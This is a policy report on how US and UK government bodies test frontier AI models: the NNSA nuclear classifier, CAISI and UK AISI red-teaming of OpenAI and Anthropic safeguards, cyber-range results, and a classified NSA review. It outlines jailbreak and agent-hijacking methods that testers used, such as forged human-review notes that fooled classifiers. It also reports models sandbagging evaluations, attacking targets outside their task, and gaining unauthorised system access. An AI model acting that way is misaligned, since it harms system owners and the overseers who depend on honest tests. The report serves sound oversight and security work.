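Bringing AI companies and weapons laboratories closer together also creates a risk. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that the classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the research computing around them is not. A hacker who breaks in to steal a company's AI might also get information related to nuclear weapons.

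Even a well-run classified test may not help the developer if the conclusion lacks detail. If a laboratory reports only that a model "gives meaningful help", the developer doesn't know which answers to block and can't check whether the testers made a mistake. People may also distort the conclusion as they pass it on. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. But an anonymous official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, and that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026).

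Finding a flaw and using it are different abilities, and a developer would want to know which one the testers saw the model demonstrate before deciding on safeguards. The developer should therefore agree with the laboratory before the test on what the conclusion will cover: what help the model gave, what kind of attacker received it, how it compared with help from other sources, which safeguards were on, and how sure the testers are.

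### How Anthropic and NNSA built the nuclear classifier

Anthropic's partnership with NNSA started as a classified test and later became more like joint threat modelling. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. The red-teaming pilot was to run until February 2025. Anthropic withheld the findings from the public, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations that could then run their own tests.

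Anthropic's account does not explain how NNSA turned its classified knowledge into a list of risk indicators that the company's staff could read, but a person can recognise a worrying question without knowing the answer. Suppose only one way of making a component works, and which one is secret. An indicator could state only that detailed questions about making such components are a warning sign, especially from someone who also asks how to avoid export checks.

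This keeps the secret but has two drawbacks. Readers can still see from the list which topics worry NNSA, so they have to protect it. They also don't learn the reasons behind each indicator, so it is hard for them to extend the list to cases that NNSA did not foresee.

Anthropic's staff tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts they had written using NNSA's examples as models, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

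In this test, which Anthropic calls preliminary, the classifier had a 94.8% detection rate and no false alarms. This is good evidence that it reproduces NNSA's judgement on prompts modelled on NNSA's examples, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a real weapons effort, whose members might spread innocent-looking questions over many accounts. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds. The figures would be more convincing if they came from prompts that played no part in the refinement, but Anthropic does not say whether they did.

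Anthropic has since used the classifier on an unstated percentage of Claude's traffic, as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. If that percentage were 50%, a classifier that caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations it screened would catch only about 47% of all harmful conversations.

In live use, the classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's own red teamers sent Claude as part of their routine work. The red teamers did not know about the classifier, so this was closer to a blind trial, and the result is encouraging. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any.

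Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers in partnership with NNSA. It writes that it is making "these resources" available but doesn't specify whether they include the list of indicators. A developer that received only the method would still have to ask NNSA for the knowledge that makes it useful. Even with both the method and that knowledge, the developer could monitor only the conversations on its own service. A company that releases its model's weights can't see what people ask copies running on their own computers.

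NNSA tests Claude and may also be a customer for it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. In December 2025 the agency asked industry for information on AI that it could use in its own work, according to its *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025). Anthropic lists both the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, among its past projects with the Department of Energy. A customer has good reason to look for faults in a product, but it may also want to stay on good terms with the supplier, and the supplier may be slow to dispute the customer's findings.

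Politics can strain such a partnership. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, even though US intelligence agencies had recently worked with the company to test their systems, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to comply, but said it did not believe the government's concern warranted these steps. A developer that relies on one agency for threat knowledge should plan for losing that source.

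### What a test on invented prompts says about rare threats

Harmful prompts were common in the classifier's test but are rare in real traffic, and this changes what a flag means.

As a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises about 9.5 true flags (10 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Yet the filter classifies about 99.9% of all conversations correctly. A filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly while missing every harmful conversation.

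Overall accuracy, which Axios reported as 96%, is the wrong figure to look at because it mostly reflects how well the classifier catches harmful prompts, which made up nearly three quarters of the test. In live use the false alarm rate matters at least as much, and the test contains less evidence about it. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 prompts could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

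The number of false alarms also depends on which conversations the error rate applies to. Most people talk to Claude about things like cooking or computer code, which should hardly ever set off a nuclear classifier. The harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear topics and so harder to classify correctly. If 1,000 of a million conversations concern nuclear topics, wrongly flagging 3.7% of those would raise 37 false alarms, compared with about 37,000 if the same rate applied to all million. The number of false alarms can rise suddenly when the news changes, as happened with the conversations about the Middle East.

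A developer can tolerate many false alarms if a second check removes most of them. In the illustration, a second check that cleared 99% of the false flags and kept all the true ones would leave about 20 conversations for staff to read, about half of them genuine. Anthropic's review of several flagged conversations together is one such check. But each extra check may also discard true flags, so the developer should measure detection after the last check as well as after the first filter.

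A reader of such a test should ask how many harmless prompts it used, how closely they resembled real conversations, and what share of live flags were genuine. Published cases don't provide this information. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This shows that worrying cases occur, but calculating their rate would also require the number of conversations that Anthropic searched.

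### Whether agencies have the right attackers in mind

A developer consults the government because it expects officials to understand attackers better than it does. Critics may doubt this because security agencies have spent decades watching other states, and most of what they know about failed attacks comes from cases where the attackers had no AI model to help them.

NNSA's own documents give the critics some support. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, a budget request, lists Russia and China first among current threats, then states such as Iran, and then terrorists and other non-state groups that might acquire nuclear or radioactive material. A state with a weapons programme has its own experts, so it probably gains less from a commercial chatbot than a small group would. If NNSA based its indicators on the questions a state's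 engineers ask, the classifier could miss an amateur who asks different ones.

But the same request also funds work on improvised nuclear devices and devices that spread radioactive material, the weapons one would expect terrorists to use. NNSA's emphasis on material is probably right too, because no model can supply enriched uranium. A developer that ignored the agency would have to rely on its own threat model, which is based on public cases and guesswork. So the criticism that agencies think only about states is fairly weak for nuclear weapons. It may be stronger for biology, where a small team can do a good deal with ordinary laboratory equipment.

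The objection that the knowledge is out of date is harder to answer. If most groups used to fail at a step that models now make easy, testers who relied on an agency's records would focus on the wrong step. NNSA recognises the problem, warning in the budget request that AI could "enable new proliferation pathways". The agency also plans to develop and retain experts who can apply nuclear science to AI, which suggests that it doesn't think it has enough of them. Murphy spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a group of national security professionals, and then stressed in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields.

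Developers can supply some of the newer evidence, because they see what people ask their models. The people Anthropic reported stopping were scientists, who do not fit a threat model built around state programmes or beginners with chatbots. An agency that learned of such cases could revise its threat model, and the developer could then revise its tests. Anthropic and NNSA worked this way while refining the classifier. However, Anthropic describes no schedule for updating the indicators afterwards, and its models have improved a great deal since 2025.

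Someone reviewing an assessment can check for this problem without seeing secrets. They can ask which kinds of attacker the threat model covers, when the most recent case it is based on occurred, and when the agency last changed it because of something the developer found.

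## Testing by civilian government institutes

A developer that wants the US government to test a model will usually start with CAISI, which the commerce secretary has made industry's main contact for such tests. UK AISI does similar work. Much of this testing needs no classified information. The testers look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, tell the developer the results privately, and test again after it makes fixes.

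### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to both companies' new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). They also provided for joint research on measuring abilities and reducing risks. Tech Monitor reported that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies.

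On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk takes the earlier partnerships to be those with OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the wording. NIST did not say which terms had changed. CAISI's access survived a change of president, so both sides presumably find it useful, but a developer can't assume that new officials will keep the terms it agreed to.

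By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released. The total seems to include tests done after release as well as before, and NIST doesn't break it down by company, test length or kind of risk, so readers can't use it to judge how thorough the tests were.

CAISI can also test some models without an agreement. It examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, and concluded that the model underperformed on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov.

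NIST writes that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). For example, if CAISI were testing what a model knows about nerve agents, it could ask a chemist from a national laboratory to grade the answers. A developer should ask which agencies will see its model and the results, because some of them may have other uses for what they learn.

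Nextgov reported that the three companies' models "will be tested" in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. A company's agreement with CAISI therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested its models against classified knowledge.

### An evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe similar procedures for working with the two institutes. Together they show most of the choices that the companies and the institutes have to make.

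The developer and the institute first agree on which risks to test, which version of the model to use, and who will see the results. They also need to agree on what counts as a failure. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI's own policies defined what counted as misuse. This makes it easy to decide whether an attack worked, but if the policy wrongly permits a request, a dangerous answer to it won't count as a failure. Someone who knows the threat should therefore review the policy too. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse, which would make such a review possible.

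UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. Testers with only a few days of access would probably have time for little more than the attacks they already know.

The two sides also choose whether the model stays on the developer's computers while the testers send it questions, or the institute hosts a copy. The Federation of American Scientists memo on a larger CAISI points out that some evaluations require full access to the weights, and that CAISI would need very secure computers to host the weights without an unacceptable risk of theft. The non-profit OpenMined has worked on ways for two parties to run a test without showing each other their secrets.

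**Reduced safeguards.** The developer provides a version of the model with some safeguards removed, which both companies call "helpful-only". Testers use it to measure the model's abilities and to judge how well a jailbreak works. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. Suppose the unprotected model answers 80 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, and the protected model answers 30 of them once someone has jailbroken it. The jailbreak gets past the safeguards but recovers less than half of the model's ability.

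Anthropic gave testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against the weakest version and then adapt it to the stronger ones. Anthropic also told them how the safeguards worked and gave them a list of known weaknesses, so that they didn't waste time looking in the wrong places.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers must decide whether to let testers read it. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors, separate models that check conversations for misuse. Anthropic let testers see its classifiers' scores. Someone who can see why a monitor blocked one request and allowed another can improve an attack much faster.

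Testers might also want to read the tested model's reasoning, since it may show that the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Neither company mentions sharing this reasoning.

OpenAI also made testing easier for UK AISI than it would be for a real attacker by switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI could then keep trying after attempts that might have got a real user banned. Testing this way finds more faults, but the results are harder to apply to real attackers. Towards the end of the work, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests), and they set off many warnings while developing one.

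OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried this and eventually lead to a ban. That is plausible if the attacker has one account, but less so if they have fifty. A good test report covers both what the testers achieved with their special access and what they could have done without it.

Testers report a fault privately, the developer repairs it, and the testers try again. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with its testers during critical phases. When retesting, testers should repeat the original attack and try variations, because a repair may stop only the exact version that the developer saw. If the model is released before this process is finished, the developer's risk report should list the faults still unrepaired at release.

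Testing should continue after release because the product changes and attackers learn new methods. The 2024 agreements gave CAISI access at this stage, and Anthropic reports that government testers found weaknesses in its safeguards before and after deployment.

The institute and the developer should settle who may publish the results before testing starts, because a developer that dislikes the findings has a reason to resist publication later. A reasonable agreement would let the institute publish its conclusions after a fixed period, and would let the developer request the removal of details that would help an attacker, but not of the conclusions.

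The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers improve their security. The two can conflict, because if an institute publishes a result that embarrasses one developer, other developers may be less willing to work with it.

### Faults that developers repaired

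The companies' accounts describe these faults, among others:

| What the institutes tested | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two software flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session | Fixed both within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Product settings that let harmful material in or out without any check | Changed the settings |
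| OpenAI's monitors | Universal jailbreaks, some of which testers found by hand and some with automated tools | Improved the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's classifiers | False notes claiming that a human had reviewed the conversation, which got past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations | Redesigned the safeguards |

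Anthropic's redesign is probably the most valuable of these repairs. The company decided that the jailbreak revealed a whole class of weaknesses, so it restructured the safeguards to deal with them all instead of blocking only that jailbreak. A developer that only patches individual attacks may make many repairs and still have a system that is easy to break.

The ChatGPT Agent case shows why testers need time. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Further work showed that an attacker could combine the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker could then control the computers available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user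 on websites the user had logged into.

The combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.5³). If CAISI had lost access before its second look, it would have reported two harmless flaws.

Both companies chose which faults to describe, and they described ones they had repaired. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI writes that some led to product changes, some to better policy enforcement and some to further training of its classifiers, but it doesn't say whether any remained unresolved. It also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but it gives no success rates from before and after the changes to show how much stronger.

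The institutes' own statements add little detail. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI found security problems while working with UK AISI. Like UK AISI's statement, it refers readers to the companies' posts. So there is good evidence that government testers find real faults the companies had missed, but much less about how many faults remain.

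The accounts also mostly cover safeguards. They leave out what the institutes concluded about the models' ability to help with an attack, which is the part of an assessment where a developer most needs government knowledge.

### What UK AISI has published on cyber attacks

UK AISI is part of the British government but publishes some of its findings about models' abilities under its own name. CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. One group of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, short exercises in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

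The other tests used cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that it would take human experts around 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

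In May the AI Security Institute reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the same range in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that range before.

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions could easily have produced these results by chance in ten runs each. The 95% intervals for the true success rate are about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. The success on the second range is better evidence that the later version had improved.

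UK AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, even without a new release. A test of an early version can therefore be out of date by launch day. The developer should send the institute the version it intends to release, and its risk report should identify exactly which version the institute tested.

These ranges are small networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them. Tests on them can show whether a model can finish an attack once inside a poorly protected organisation, but not whether it could get into a bank, where staff watch for intruders and shut them out.

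The April result may also understate what the model can do. UK AISI gave it a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could run it for longer.

UK AISI also explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it the network access to do so. The test therefore measured whether the model could carry out an attack, not whether it would start one unasked.

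UK AISI addressed that second question in a test of GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026. In a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, The Next Web reported. It did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model. A test like this can show that a model has this tendency and whether it is growing from one model to the next, but not how often the released product would do the same, because its safeguards are on and its tasks are different. Even so, a developer should take the result seriously, since customers will also give the model broad tasks and won't watch every step.

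### Voluntary access and short tests

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review.

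One advantage of voluntary testing is that companies may actively help the testers, whereas a company that only wanted to comply with a law could just hand over its model. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI, and Anthropic's engineers held frequent technical discussions with the testers.

But voluntary testing covers only willing developers, and a developer may become less willing when a finding threatens a release. A law could require basic access and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. That seems better than relying on goodwill for both, provided the government has enough testers to avoid delaying releases needlessly. Gottheimer's bill would partly address delay by letting a developer deploy its model if the government missed its deadline.

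Testers also have limited time. The voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 calls for would give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards took about three months. Thirty days may be enough to run tests that an institute has already built, but discoveries like the one in ChatGPT Agent depend on people having time to return to a problem they had dismissed. Readers of a test report therefore need to know how long the testers had, because a finding of "no serious faults" warrants caution if testing lasted only a week.

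Cyber tests are themselves risky. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations.

### CAISI's staff, leadership and legal standing

Both institutes depend on small teams with unusual combinations of skills. CAISI found the attack on ChatGPT Agent because its team understood both ordinary software flaws and how people can mislead an AI agent. An institute may lose the ability to do this kind of work if two or three such people leave, even if it keeps all its agreements. Outsiders would see few signs of the loss, though the institute's reports might begin to list only familiar attacks.

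CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

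If the second account is right, the government may struggle to hire people with inside knowledge of frontier models, since most of them gained it at the companies CAISI tests. A director shouldn't judge a recent employer's models, but the usual remedy is recusal from those cases, which would not have required him to leave.

Fall took over in April, announced the agreements with the three companies in May, and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director as well.

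In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

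The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics of CAISI's closer ties with the White House fear officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect CAISI to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since a warning about a dangerous model would reach the president's advisers sooner, but they would also have more chances to shape it. CAISI could reduce the risk of interference by giving the developer its written findings before it briefs the White House, so that someone outside the government has a copy that officials cannot change.

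CAISI also had no law establishing it when the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance a bill that would do so. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum Congress allowed CAISI for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

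A law would make CAISI harder to close but would not necessarily give it power over developers. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the White House study whether CAISI needs such powers, including the right to test models and to demand evidence after an incident.

Without a law, the administration can reorganise CAISI much as it likes, and it has already changed the centre's name twice. A developer that relies on CAISI's tests should agree in writing who will hold its confidential material if the centre moves or closes, and who will finish any test under way.

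## The classified United States review of frontier models

CAISI can do much of its testing without classified information. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a different kind of review, in which both the test and the pass mark are secret, and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role. The review is voluntary for developers and covers only models' cyber abilities.

### What the order provides

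Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) and a voluntary framework for developers. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share the work. The Pentagon acts through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three departments need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

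Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to use the benchmark to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director. Read literally, this phrase gives the NSA's director the decision on the threshold. It presumably also covers the decision on each model, since the order names nobody else to make it. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score, the threshold, both or neither.

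The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not define a trusted partner. But in another section it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This suggests that Trump's advisers had organisations like these in mind.

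Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often describe them as the period before public release. If the government uses all 30 days and the partners then have the model for another month before its public release, the public gets it about 60 days after the government does.

The order also offers developers some protection. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use, nondisclosure and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model). Officials had to work out the details in the framework.

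Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but this limit does not affect the government's powers under other laws, including its power to control exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would have to sue under a contract or another law.

### The unpublished framework

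Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. A White House official said that it was unclassified but that this did not oblige the administration to broadcast it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials are therefore keeping the framework private by choice, unlike the benchmark, which they have been ordered to keep secret.

On 4 August the White House went through the framework with companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and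 Google had commented on a draft beforehand.

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. It excludes models whose weights the developer publishes. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. The submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them.

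The White House also agreed to the companies' request to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model by giving them to different users) during development without government interference, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. In early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). More than 25 groups from the left and right then asked the White House to release it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still had not released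 it. A month later, the criteria for trusted partners were still not public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The government has not published a list of participants. Nolan writes that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology points out that the White House announced no agreements.

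Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models" on the market. He did not name the companies or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He also did not say whether the process was fully running.

The government had early access to some models before the framework existed. It worked with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model that month. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror these evaluations.

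### A hypothetical developer in the process

Suppose a mid-sized American company has almost finished a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. It wants to give the model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. This is what it can find out at each step:

| Step | What the company knows | What is secret or undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to apply | The review covers cyber ability and is voluntary | The threshold is classified, and the framework's key terms reportedly lack clear definitions |
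| Asking whether the model is covered | The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials | How long this takes, what access it requires, and whether the company learns its score |
| Handing over the model | The government gets up to 30 days, with protections for the company's secrets | The wording of the protections is unpublished |
| Choosing trusted partners | The company and the government choose together | The criteria, and who decides if they disagree |
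| Getting the result | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | What counts as a bad result, and whether the company can appeal |
| Releasing the model | Section 3 authorises no licensing requirement | Whether the government would use other powers to stop the release |

The company would have to hand the model over by 30 January to allow the full 30 days. But the order sets no time limit on deciding whether the model is covered, so the company should request that decision well before then, perhaps in November. Officials reportedly want to see a nearly finished model, however, and the November version may be weaker than the final one. The company could ask for a provisional decision and agree in advance on how large an improvement would require a new decision.

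The company could use public tests as a rough guide to its chances of passing the threshold, but it would not know whether the NSA's benchmark measures anything similar. A model that does well on known flaws in a web browser might do badly against the equipment in a power station, and the company would not know which matters more to the NSA.

Nolan, citing Axios, reports that the framework would limit employees' access to their company's model during the review. This could make the review safer, since some of OpenAI's agents that broke into another company in July were running on an unreleased model. But if the NSA finds a weakness in the safeguards, the company's engineers will need the model to fix it.

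The order also has no rule for what happens if the NSA decides that the model is dangerous. Section 3 would allow the company to delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead. Going ahead would be risky, however, because the government could still use its export controls.

Before handing anything over, the company should therefore get written confirmation of who may use the model and for what purposes, when the government will delete its copy, which employees can keep working on the model, and who will hear an objection to the findings. This will be much easier for a company with a large legal team and existing contacts in Washington. A company that hasn't read the framework may not know which of these questions the framework already answers.

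### Criticisms of the review and the replies

Most critics object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders won't learn the criteria or the reasons for any result.

The main argument for secrecy, given by Campus Technology, is that attackers could use detailed tests of hacking ability to evaluate or improve their own systems. Developers could also train their models on published tests. These are good reasons to hide the benchmark, but they do not apply to deadlines, appeals or the choice of partners. Officials could publish most of the framework without revealing any test questions.

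The Federation of American Scientists objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. For instance, a faulty practice network might make a dangerous model fail a task. The developer could not see the task, so only the agency responsible for the fault could notice it.

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations that universities and non-profits run for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as officials do under FedRAMP,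 the programme in which outside assessors check cloud services before agencies use them. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts.

The proposal would probably help with technical errors. It would do less to make the review independent of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. A centre may hesitate to tell its sponsor that the threshold is in the wrong place. Having the assessors also report to a congressional committee with access to classified information would reduce this problem. The present design requires the director to consult other officials, but they all serve the same president, and the director does not need their consent.

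The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The leading American companies have at least come to the meetings, so the larger gap for now seems to be open-weight models. Nolan notes that the models that most worry Washington include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

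Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense for Chinese ones, since their developers would be very unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and it can download them after release anyway. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models. Review before release matters more for these than for closed models, because the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

Critics disagree about what should replace the voluntary review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI publicly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the administration is creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Both object partly to unaccountable officials. A civilian agency could publish the rules and hear appeals while the NSA ran the secret tests. This would answer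 much of Trahan's concern, though Thierer might still object.

The review's narrow scope is easier to defend. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen, but other bodies, including NNSA and CAISI, look at such risks. Cyber ability is also easier to measure, because an attack on a practice system either works or doesn't. However, a buyer who hears that a model has been through "the government's review" may wrongly assume that the reviewers also checked for biological risks.

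### The examiner as a customer

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). The NSA therefore has to judge whether a model is dangerous while also trying to obtain advanced models for its own work.

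Kosiba linked the talks with developers to the model-testing programme, and also said that the agency needed to acquire and use the technology more aggressively. ExecutiveGov writes that access could mean using a company's online service, running a copy in a government-controlled environment, or testing the security of classified networks. Only some of these uses relate to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

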